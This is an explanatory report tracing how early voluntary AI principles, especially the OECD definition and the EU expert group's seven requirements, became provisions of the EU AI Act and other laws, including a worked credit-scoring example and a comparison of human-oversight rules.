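# How early AI principles shaped binding law and frontier safety commitments

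## The principles of 2017 to 2019 and how their influence can be traced

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers, technology companies and governments published many statements of principle on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). These principles were voluntary, so no court or regulator could enforce them. Some of their content has since reappeared in law and in company commitments. The European Union (EU) adopted the AI Act, which carries heavy fines, in 2024. The Act's definition of an AI system is very close to one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The Act also imposes duties on several subjects that an EU expert group had listed in 2019 as requirements of trustworthy AI. From 2023, the companies that develop the most capable models made a series of voluntary safety pledges,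 known as the frontier commitments, which address some of the same subjects.

Similarities between the earlier and later texts sometimes reflect direct influence, but people who think about the same technology often arrive at the same worries without having read each other's work. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the early documents were, who wrote them and what force they had.

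### Four early documents

The oldest of the four came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had invited leading figures from universities and industry to find out whether they agreed on where AI should go. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff distilled a list from existing reports, surveyed the participants before the meeting, had small groups rework the wording on site, and then polled everyone on each version of each principle. The final list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants.

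The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues". The first two groups contain much that later became standard, such as safety, privacy and human control over what to delegate to machines. The last group, which is more unusual, calls for planning for catastrophic and existential risks, strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The principles are aimed mainly at researchers and developers, but anyone can sign them. The institute counts 5,720 signatures, which create no legal obligation.

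Google's AI Principles are an example of a company code. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, published them on 7 June 2018, after more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a military project that used AI to assess drone footage, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Google set seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit the other principles. It also named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The first, technology likely to cause "overall harm", had an exception for cases where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The principles applied only to Google, which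 could change them at any time and removed the list of excluded applications in 2025.

The third document has a more official pedigree. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives an inside account, having coordinated the group. The experts published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. They wrote for "AI practitioners", meaning anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems other than as a consumer. Trustworthy AI, in their definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. From EU fundamental rights they drew four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm,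 fairness and explicability), and from those principles they derived seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) explains what the headings cover. Transparency, for instance, includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and accountability includes audits and a means of redress. The guidelines also include a list of practical questions that developers can use to check a system against the requirements. Long-term risks, which had a whole section at Asilomar, badly divided this group. None of the seven requirements mentions artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual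 task that a human can, but Smuha recalls that the group's members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting.

On 22 May 2019, ministers of the OECD countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles, usually called the OECD AI Principles, ask that AI serve people's well-being and inclusive, sustainable growth; that it respect human-centred values and treat people fairly; that it be transparent and explainable; that it be robust, secure and safe; and that those who build or run it be accountable for how it functions. The text also makes five recommendations on national policy, covering matters such as research funding and the labour market. It is addressed mainly to governments, but also calls on "AI actors", including companies, to apply the principles. Forty-two countries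 signed up at the start, comprising the OECD's 36 members at the time and six others. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the same text, extending support to China and Russia. The ministers also agreed on a definition of an AI system, which formally applied only "for the purpose of this Recommendation" but which legislators later used elsewhere.

### Soft law, binding law, recitals and articles

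All four documents are soft law, meaning written, publicly endorsed norms that no court or regulator can enforce, but some carry more weight than others. The OECD's Recommendations, unlike its Decisions, do not bind member states, but they do carry "a political commitment" and an expectation that governments will do their best. The expert group's guidelines were formally outside advice, yet the Commission welcomed them in an official Communication on the day they appeared, which Smuha describes as rare among the reports of some 700 active expert groups. A Google executive who ignored the company's principles in 2018 would have had to answer to colleagues and the press, whereas Asilomar signatories had no particular person or body to answer to.

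Binding law consists of rules that a court or regulator can enforce, and an EU regulation is a strong form of it. *What Does AI Success Look Like* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such regulation with the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts, which are commitments by governments. A regulation takes effect without national legislation and binds private companies as well as states. Individuals can rely on it directly in national courts. Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

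A regulation's duties are in its articles, however. The recitals that precede them are numbered statements explaining why the legislators acted and what they had in mind. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duty by themselves. For example, the EU AI Act classes software for screening job applicants as a high-risk AI system, one that must meet the Act's main requirements because of what people use it for. Article 14 obliges a company that sells such software to design it so that a human being can effectively oversee it. Human oversight also appears in Recital 27, where the legislators recall the expert group's seven "non-binding ethical principles". Once the duty applies, a regulator can fine the company for breaching Article 14 but not Recital 27, though a judge unsure what Article 14 requires may consult the recital.

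A mention in a recital is good evidence that legislators had a document in view, but it is no evidence that the document now binds anyone, so it does not show that the early principles "became law".

### Two expectations

In 2019 people disagreed about what this soft law would lead to. Some expected legislation to build on it. Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the expert group, and Daniel Leufer argued in *Laying down the law on AI*, written for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, that the guidelines could only be a first step, but a useful one. They reasoned that moving from voluntary adherence to regulation should be easier because the group had based its ethical principles on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law. Smuha also expected ethics to inform later rules. This expectation was supported by the expert group's second report, of June 2019, in which the experts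 asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives.

The same hope appeared at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) presented nine principles that a Council committee had proposed expressly as the basis for a legal framework. They wrote that codifying the principles would create interlocking rights and obligations.

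Others expected the principles to serve as an argument against law. Ben Wagner's "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" had made this case in 2018, and the practice it criticized became known as ethics-washing, in which a company professes ethical principles so that legislators will see no need for binding rules. Commenters on the expert group's draft raised the charge against the group itself. Hidvegi and Leufer shared part of the worry. They warned that too much attention to ethics could make people lose sight of enforceable law, and they objected that the Commission had given business representatives a majority in the group. Their two views are compatible, since a voluntary text can be a first step towards law or the end of the process, depending on what the legislator does next.

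The experts denied any such intent. The AI HLEG (2018) had already written in its draft that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and did not aim to deter it. After the consultation, a small legal task force went through the text to separate legal duties from ethical ones. Smuha adds that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that an expert group has no power to issue anything else, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new laws. These points clear the experts of bad intent but do not really answer the objection, which is about how others might use the text. Lawyers at Covington, writing in Inside Privacy (2019), could not tell from the final version whether the group supported any specific further regulation, and a company that wanted none could have read it the same way.

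In the EU, at least, the optimists turned out to be right. Smuha's 2025 *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* reports that the Commission had no new regulation in view when it appointed its expert group in 2018. It changed course because the group pointed out legal gaps, civil society organisations demanded mandatory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. If this account is right, people who feared that ethics would displace law helped to prevent that. Smuha was a participant and might be expected to favour the expert group, but also credits outsiders, including campaigners who had complained that guidelines were not enough.

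### What counts as evidence of influence

Safety, transparency, privacy and accountability appear in nearly every set of AI principles. Two committees that never met would probably both list them, so a shared theme is very weak evidence that one text shaped another. Four kinds of evidence are stronger: explicit citation, copied wording, the drafting record, and people who helped draft both texts.

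Recital 27 explicitly cites the 2019 guidelines and lists all seven requirements. Recital 7 goes a little further, stating that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. A citation shows that the later drafters knew the earlier text, but not whether any article would have read differently without it.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system and the OECD's revised definition share thirty consecutive words, which rules out coincidence. The dates suggest that the EU borrowed from the OECD, whose Council adopted the revised wording on 8 November 2023, before EU negotiators reached their compromise on the Act that December. However, the OECD records that it changed one word partly for "alignment with other international processes", so some borrowing may have gone the other way.

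The drafting record consists of the mandates, reports and official explanations in which drafters state what they worked from. Before the AI Act existed, the European Commission wrote that the seven requirements "are guiding the upcoming legislative steps in AI", which shows that it was already treating the guidelines as material for legislation. But the statement is too general to establish which requirement guided which rule, and the Commission had some interest in showing that its own expert group had been useful.

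Several members of the EU's expert group also sat in the group that prepared the OECD principles, and the Commission had a seat there too. Smuha uses this overlap to explain why the two documents converge and why both use the term "trustworthy AI". The overlap explains well how ideas could pass between the groups. It is less helpful for deciding where a given idea began, because the groups worked in the same months, although Smuha credits the shared term to the EU side.

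In a fifth case, similar wording is not enough to prove influence. The Asilomar participants wanted AI systems to be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Two years later, the OECD ministers wanted them "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". The likeness is striking, but the shared words are ordinary engineering vocabulary. In their preamble, the ministers cite earlier OECD instruments and United Nations documents by name, but acknowledge outside work on AI only in a general phrase. Influence remains possible, since Asilomar was well known to people in the field (Smuha lists it among the earlier efforts).

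### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference |
| 25 April 2018 | European Commission's AI strategy |
| 7 June 2018 | Google's AI Principles |
| 28 June 2018 | First meeting of the EU expert group |
| 18 December 2018 | Draft Ethics Guidelines |
| 8 April 2019 | Final Ethics Guidelines |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles |
| 26 June 2019 | Expert group's policy recommendations |
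| 19 February 2020 | Commission's White Paper on AI |
| July 2020 | Final assessment list; end of the expert group's mandate |
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal for the AI Act |
| July 2023 | First frontier commitments, announced by the White House |
| 8 November 2023 | Revised OECD definition of an AI system |
| December 2023 | Political agreement on the AI Act |
| 3 May 2024 | Revised OECD AI Principles |
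| 13 June 2024 | Signature of the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force of the AI Act |
| February 2025 | Start of the AI Act's prohibitions; Google's revised principles |
| August 2025 | Start of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | General date of application in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |

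## The OECD definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act and other laws

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest case of an early text that became binding law. The EU AI Act uses a slightly reworded version to determine which products fall under its rules for AI systems. The wording changed several times, and the OECD and the EU's legislators borrowed from each other.

### From a textbook to Article 3(1)

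The OECD definition goes back to a university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig describe an AI system as an agent, something that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. In a self-driving car, the radar is a sensor, the engine is an actuator, and a program turns what the radar detects into commands for the engine. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD's experts acknowledged adapting this scheme and drew a very similar diagram.

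The version that ministers adopted in May 2019 is much shorter. It covers any "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. A second sentence adds that AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its own definition in *A definition of AI* (2018), for use in its reports. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) quotes the group as describing systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and acting to achieve specific goals. The AI Act instead followed the OECD's definition, which avoids the word "intelligent". This is an advantage in a statute, because a court would otherwise have to decide what intelligence is before it could apply the law.

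The European Commission's April 2021 proposal kept the OECD's human-defined objectives, three kinds of output and influence on the environment. It replaced "machine-based system" with "software" and mentioned autonomy only in a recital. It also added "content" to the outputs, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. To count as AI, software had to be developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems that apply rules supplied by specialists; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

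The last part caused the most trouble, since almost any program uses some statistics or search. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a compilation of comments from member states, Ireland worried that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes. In a companion Council paper, another delegation worried that "software" might leave out AI built purely in hardware. Other critics disliked having any list, because a developer could escape the law by choosing an unlisted technique. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, observed that most regulators had avoided narrow definitions because they feared these would soon be obsolete. Some campaigners wanted the law to cover all automated decisions, arguing that simple software can harm people as much as AI can.

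The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, deleted Annex I in late 2022. The Council's definition required a system that "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It no longer listed statistical methods, but the Council moved several of them into new recitals, which counted logistic regression, an old and simple technique, as machine learning. The Council also stated that a system running only on rules written by people is not AI.

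In June 2023 the European Parliament went back to the OECD text. It restored "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy", named no techniques, and explained in a recital that it wanted to align the definition with the work of international organisations. But it changed "human-defined" objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones. For example, a self-driving car may have the explicit objective of reaching an address and the implicit objective of not hitting anyone on the way. The Parliament also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones and removed "content" from the list of outputs, treating it as a kind of prediction.

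The OECD adopted its revision that November, shortly before the EU's negotiators agreed on the final text. The three main texts compare as follows.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
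| What it does | "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | adds "content" | includes "content" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
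| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

Nearly everything the OECD added to its definition in 2023 had already appeared in an EU draft. Trincado Castán finds "content" in the Commission's proposal, "infers" in the Council's text, and "explicit or implicit" and "physical" in the Parliament's. Only adaptiveness was new, and the EU then took it from the OECD.

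According to the OECD's explanatory memorandum, quoted by Sun and colleagues, the revision of its definition was meant to support "broad alignment" with definitions then under negotiation in the EU and elsewhere. This is better evidence of influence than the order of publication, which does not prove who thought of a phrase first, since most EU governments also belong to the OECD and their officials could carry ideas either way. The OECD might well have added "content" without any European example, because by 2023 it needed to make clear that generative AI was covered. The OECD's revision history for the Recommendation shows that the definition changed six months before the rest of the text. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported an expectation that the EU would incorporate the new wording. The influence therefore ran in both directions, and the AI Act adopted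 from the OECD several ideas that had first appeared in the Act's own drafts.

### What changed when the definition set the scope of a law

In its explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) describes the definition as broad and accepts that people using it in a particular context may need further criteria to narrow it. This breadth does little harm in a voluntary text. If a government misjudges whether its tax software is an AI system, at worst it applies some sensible principles unnecessarily. Under the AI Act, however, the rules for AI systems can apply to a product only if it meets the definition.

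The legislators made two changes that reflect this new function. In the OECD's 2023 text, autonomy appears in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ. The AI Act makes autonomy part of the test, using the 2019 phrase "designed to operate", which the OECD had just dropped. It also moves adaptiveness, the ability to keep learning in use, into the main sentence, but with the word "may", so a system can qualify without it.

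Neither change does much to separate AI from other software, because an ordinary payroll program also runs without constant human control, pursues an objective and produces outputs that affect people. The boundary therefore depends mainly on the verb "infers". Under Recital 12, inference covers the process of obtaining outputs and the capability to derive models or algorithms from data. The definition should exclude "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that only execute rules written by people, according to the recital. The recital also lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference. These were two of the three parts of the old Annex I, but they now appear in a recital and not as a closed list.

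### A credit score and the seven elements

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to explain the definition further. It did so in February 2025 and adopted the final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), that July. The guidelines divide Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, possible adaptiveness, explicit or implicit objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

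Credit scoring is a good test of them. The Act lists it among the high-risk uses, yet many banks compute their scores by logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that a borrower will default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income or past late payments, and each *w* is that fact's weight. Training means choosing the weights and the constant *b* so that the formula fits the records of earlier borrowers. The bank can then convert the result into points on a scorecard. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) constructs a scorecard in which an applicant with no payments 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points and one with a single such payment loses 14. Every 20 points double the odds of avoiding serious default, so this 22-point difference cuts the odds to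 slightly less than half.

Such a score easily meets most of the seven elements. It is machine-based because it runs on a computer. It has enough autonomy because the Commission asks only for "some degree of independence" from human action. A clerk may type in the applicant's details, but nobody controls how the program turns them into a score. It does not change in use, but adaptiveness is optional. Its explicit objective is to minimise a measure of prediction error that its developers wrote down. Its output is a prediction, which becomes a decision if the bank applies it automatically.

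The last element, influence on an environment, is a little less clear. Sun and colleagues note that under the OECD's original scheme a credit-scoring program had no actuator of its own, so the bank employee who approved or refused the loan had to count as the actuator. The Commission requires only that a system actively affect its surroundings, which can include data flows. A score that determines who gets a loan should meet that requirement.

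This leaves inference. The European Commission locates it mainly in the phase when developers build the system, and gives supervised learning, in which a computer learns from labelled examples, as a standard case. Logistic regression fits this description, with past borrowers as the examples and repayment or default as the labels. But the Commission also excludes four groups of systems:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation
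- basic data processing, such as sorting a database
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast

A credit score does not belong in the last three groups, since its weights are learned from data and it does more than report an average. The difficulty is point 42 of the guidelines, on mathematical optimisation, where the Commission excludes systems used to "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Read literally, this covers a tool that makes regression faster, whereas a credit score is the product of a regression. But the Commission then adds that "those models" have the capacity to infer yet do not go beyond basic data processing, which seems to refer to regression models themselves. As Poretschkin points out, this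 also conflicts with Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing.

The law firm Linklaters had already criticised this part of the guidelines in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*. It objected that excluding optimisation makes little sense, because many AI tools do nothing but solve optimisation problems. It found the other terms hardly more helpful, since all computer programs use logic and most run by themselves once written.

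Poretschkin tried to make the question more precise by grading how far data, as opposed to human designers, shape the way a system turns inputs into outputs:

- **Level 0:** people write all the rules.
- **Level 1:** people choose the formula, and data determine the numbers in it.
- **Level 2:** data also select among options that people have prepared, such as which variables to use.
- **Level 3:** data determine the structure itself, as when a computer grows a decision tree.
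- **Level 4:** data determine how the system represents its inputs, as in deep neural networks.

Plain logistic regression is at Level 1, which falls outside the Act if point 42 excludes regression models, but inside it if fitting weights to data already counts as deriving a model. Levels 3 and 4 fall inside the Act on either reading, and it is unclear whether Level 2 does.

The same paper shows that a scorecard's level can depend on the steps before the regression. It built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, using logistic regression for the final step in both. For the first, a decision tree divided income and other facts into bands, and an automated procedure selected the variables. For the second, people did both by hand. Under Poretschkin's rule, the highest level of any component determines the level of the whole, so the automated scorecard is at Level 3 and the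 manual one at Level 1.

The automated and manual versions performed almost identically. On a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the automated version reached 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502. They also used the same bands for late payments. An applicant could therefore receive a similar score from either system, although only one of them certainly fell under the Act.

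This result is awkward for a law about risks to people, and it gives banks that want to avoid the high-risk rules a reason to prefer manual methods. The finding rests on one dataset, smaller than those common in the industry, but the legal problem would remain even if the performance gap were larger. Linklaters suggested that the vague boundary might matter little in practice, because the Act's heavy duties concern a few uses whose technology will often be sophisticated enough to clearly count as AI. That is plausible for facial recognition, but credit scoring is high-risk and, in many banks, technically simple.

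### Models, systems and other laws

A 2026 review by Sun and colleagues traced most of the regulatory and standards definitions of AI models and AI systems it examined back to the OECD. The researchers searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that define either term, screened 896 and included 37. They also examined more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations by hand. Some of the links to the OECD are explicit. The US standards agency NIST, for example, wrote that it had adapted its definition from the OECD and from an international standard. The manual search concentrated on the EU, the United States and China, so the finding may not hold as well elsewhere.

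The paper is critical of this success. It collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, and found that the OECD had changed its description of a model. In 2019 a model was a representation of the system's environment, like a map that the system consults. By 2024 it was a "core component" that produces outputs from inputs, and some passages described it in ways that could fit the whole system. The OECD could leave the distinction unclear because it was not assigning legal responsibility. The AI Act, however, gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of AI systems. If one company trains a language model and another adds instructions, a search tool and a content filter to make a chatbot, both need to know which parts count as the model. The European Commission expressly left that question out of its guidelines.

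Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus an interface and any other components. Under these definitions, the chatbot's filter would be part of the system, and the company that added it would be responsible for it.

None of this is a strong argument against sharing a definition of AI systems. The OECD argues that governments need some definition in order to legislate, and that a common one makes their rules easier to operate together. A company that sells the same product in Paris and San Francisco can at least start with the same question in both places. Separate definitions would probably be no clearer, because AI would be hard to distinguish from other software even without the OECD's definition. The remedy Sun and colleagues suggest is also compatible with a shared definition, because a legislator can keep the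 OECD's definition of a system and add a better definition of a model. However, the same wording may still lead to different results, because courts in different countries may interpret "infers" differently.

Three other instruments show how the borrowing works in practice.

| Instrument | Borrowed words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Opened for signature in September 2024; binds states that ratify it |
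| California's SB 53 | "for explicit or implicit objectives, infer from the input it receives" | In force since January 2026 |
| US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | In force as part of the US Code |

The convention's definition is closest to the OECD's. Trincado Castán reports that the convention's draft of December 2023 contained a definition identical to the one the OECD had adopted the month before. The American statute of 2020 still uses the OECD's older text, which refers to human-defined objectives and does not mention "content", and adds a passage on perception and models from the OECD's experts. President Biden's executive order on AI adopted the statute's version on 30 October 2023, nine days before the OECD replaced the older text.

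California's SB 53, which regulates developers of frontier models, uses the OECD's description of an AI system to define an "artificial intelligence model", though Sun and colleagues want to keep the two terms separate.

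## The expert group's seven requirements as legal duties

Many of the AI Act's duties for makers of high-risk AI systems go back to the expert group's seven requirements. The Act borrowed from these more loosely than it did from the OECD definition. No article copies a requirement, and some requirements lost far more of their content than others when they became law.

### From a checklist to a proposal

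The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Communication that accompanied the guidelines, reported that stakeholders welcomed their practical nature. That June, the Commission opened a pilot phase in which more than 350 organisations tested the guidelines' list of practical questions and sent comments.

The pilot helped the Commission argue for legislation. Its February 2020 White Paper on AI reported that existing law reflected several of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. It suggested mandatory rules for high-risk uses on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for uses such as remote biometric identification. The list had no separate heading for societal and environmental well-being,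 so that requirement had largely dropped out before anyone drafted an article of the law.

In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal, the Commission described the minimum requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG". This is better evidence than a mention in a recital, because the drafters name the source of the duties. But the Commission also wrote that the requirements were largely consistent with other international principles and that many diligent companies already met them. Some of the requirements would probably have appeared in the proposal even if the expert group had never met.

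### Parliament's general principles

In June 2023 the European Parliament tried to bring the requirements into the law more directly. Its proposed Article 4a would have required everyone who develops or uses an AI system under the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, which were all of the expert group's seven requirements except accountability. The principles would have applied even to makers of low-risk systems such as spam filters.

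The duty was weaker than it looked. A provider of a high-risk system would have satisfied the principles by meeting the Act's ordinary requirements. For other systems, companies could have applied them through standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation", so it is hard to see what a regulator could have fined anyone for. A paragraph with more practical force obliged Europe's standards bodies to take the principles into account when writing technical standards for high-risk systems.

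The final EU AI Act omits Parliament's Article 4a, but much of the article's text survives in Recital 27. The recital attributes its definitions of the principles to the expert group, yet they follow Article 4a almost word for word, which explains why the recital names seven principles but defines only six, leaving out accountability. The standards bodies no longer have an obligation and "are encouraged" to consider the principles "as appropriate". The only firmer instruction is that the principles should serve as a basis for codes of conduct, which are voluntary.

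### Where each requirement went

Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements for high-risk systems. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that markets a system under its own name after developing it or having it developed. Some fall on the deployer, the business or public authority that uses the system.

| Requirement in 2019 and its main topics | Place in the AI Act | Who is bound | How it arrived |
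|---|---|---|---|
| "Human agency and oversight": fundamental rights, user autonomy, human control | Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Providers and deployers | In part: oversight is a full duty, autonomy much less so |
| "Technical robustness and safety": security, fall-back plans, accuracy, reliability | Articles 9 and 15 | Providers | Nearly whole |
| "Privacy and data governance": privacy, data quality, access to data | Article 10 | Providers | In part: data quality is a duty, while privacy remains with data protection law |
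| "Transparency": traceability, explainability, telling people about AI | Articles 11 to 13, 50 and 86 | Providers and deployers | In part: explainability is the weakest element |
| "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness": bias, accessibility, participation | Articles 10 and 16; Article 95 for participation | Providers | In part: participation is voluntary |
| "Societal and environmental well-being": sustainability, social impact, democracy | Article 95 and Recital 27 | Almost nobody | Voluntary code and recital |
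| "Accountability": audits, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Articles 17, 43, 73 and 85 | Mainly providers | In part: redress is thin |

Of the seven requirements, the Act carries over robustness and safety most fully. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product exists. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. For example, the maker of a program that screens job applicants might decide before testing how often the program may wrongly reject a qualified person. The duty covers only risks that better design or technical information can reasonably reduce. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes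 that judgment, though in most cases the provider will make it first.

The expert group wanted developers to avoid unfair bias in general, but the legal duty is narrower. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to look for, and then take measures against, only those biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. But the article sets much more specific requirements for data than the guidelines do. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine where the data came from and what they are supposed to measure.

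Of the seven requirements, environmental and societal well-being was the most clearly weakened in the Act. In 2019 the expert group wanted developers to examine the energy and other resources that a system consumes, and to consider its effects on social relationships and democracy. Article 95 of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, leaves environmental impact to voluntary codes. Parliament's 2023 text would have required high-risk systems to record their energy consumption, but negotiators dropped this. Technical standards may come later, but *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports that the standards bodies had not yet delivered them, so the detailed documentation requirements remained undefined.

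A small part of the requirement is still binding. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident". A company must therefore tell the authorities if its system causes a chemical spill, but it has no duty to limit the system's electricity use. Separate rules require many providers of general-purpose AI models to document energy consumption.

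### Human oversight from the guidelines to Article 14

The expert group described three forms of human control. A *human in the loop* can intervene in every decision the system makes. A *human on the loop* can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation. A *human in command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it. In a recruitment department, these might be a recruiter who approves each rejection, an analyst who watches the rejection rates, and a director who can stop using the software.

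The group said the first form was often impossible or undesirable, and advised that systems with less human oversight need more testing and stricter governance. It did not say which systems needed which form, so a company could choose the lightest one and still claim to have followed the guidelines.

The White Paper made the choice more concrete with examples. In one, the rejection of an application for social security benefits takes effect only after a person has reviewed it. In another, a bank's system may reject a credit card application at once, as long as a person can review the decision afterwards. In a third, a driverless car needs a stop button or something similar.

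Article 14 uses none of the three labels. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight for which a provider must design a high-risk system has to suit its risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take. For software that ranks job applicants, the recruiter in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice if it suddenly starts putting every applicant with a foreign degree at the bottom
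- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the ranking correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a position in the list
- decide not to use the ranking, or override or reverse it
- halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

Some of this wording looks very much as if it came from the guidelines. The expert group described human command as including the decision "not to use an AI system in a particular situation" and the ability to override its decisions. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to decide, "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system", and then to override it. The guidelines' practical questions also covered a stop button and over-reliance. The legislative history does not explain why automation bias is the only cognitive bias mentioned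 in the Act. The question about over-reliance is a plausible source, though nobody has shown that the drafters took it from there.

A regulator inspecting the recruitment software could ask for its technical documentation and check whether the provider had identified the oversight measures. It could read the instructions to see whether they explain the scores and warn against over-reliance. It could also try to move a rejected applicant back into the pool. If that proved impossible, the provider would probably be in breach and could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). Someone reading the guidelines in 2019 could have asked the same questions, but the company had no duty to answer them and would not have been in breach whatever it said.

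The regulator would find it much harder to establish whether anyone exercises the oversight. A recruiter with 300 applications to review in an afternoon may never use the override button. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for each decision, and the software's provider has no control over the workload.

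Only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, has something close to a mandatory human in the loop. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to someone losing their liberty, so the exception removes much of the rule's value.

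### The critics of the 2021 proposal

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by three members of the expert group, compared the Commission's proposal with the guidelines in *AIA in-depth #3b*. It found that the proposal fully incorporated many of the requirements but missed human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, and environmental and societal well-being.

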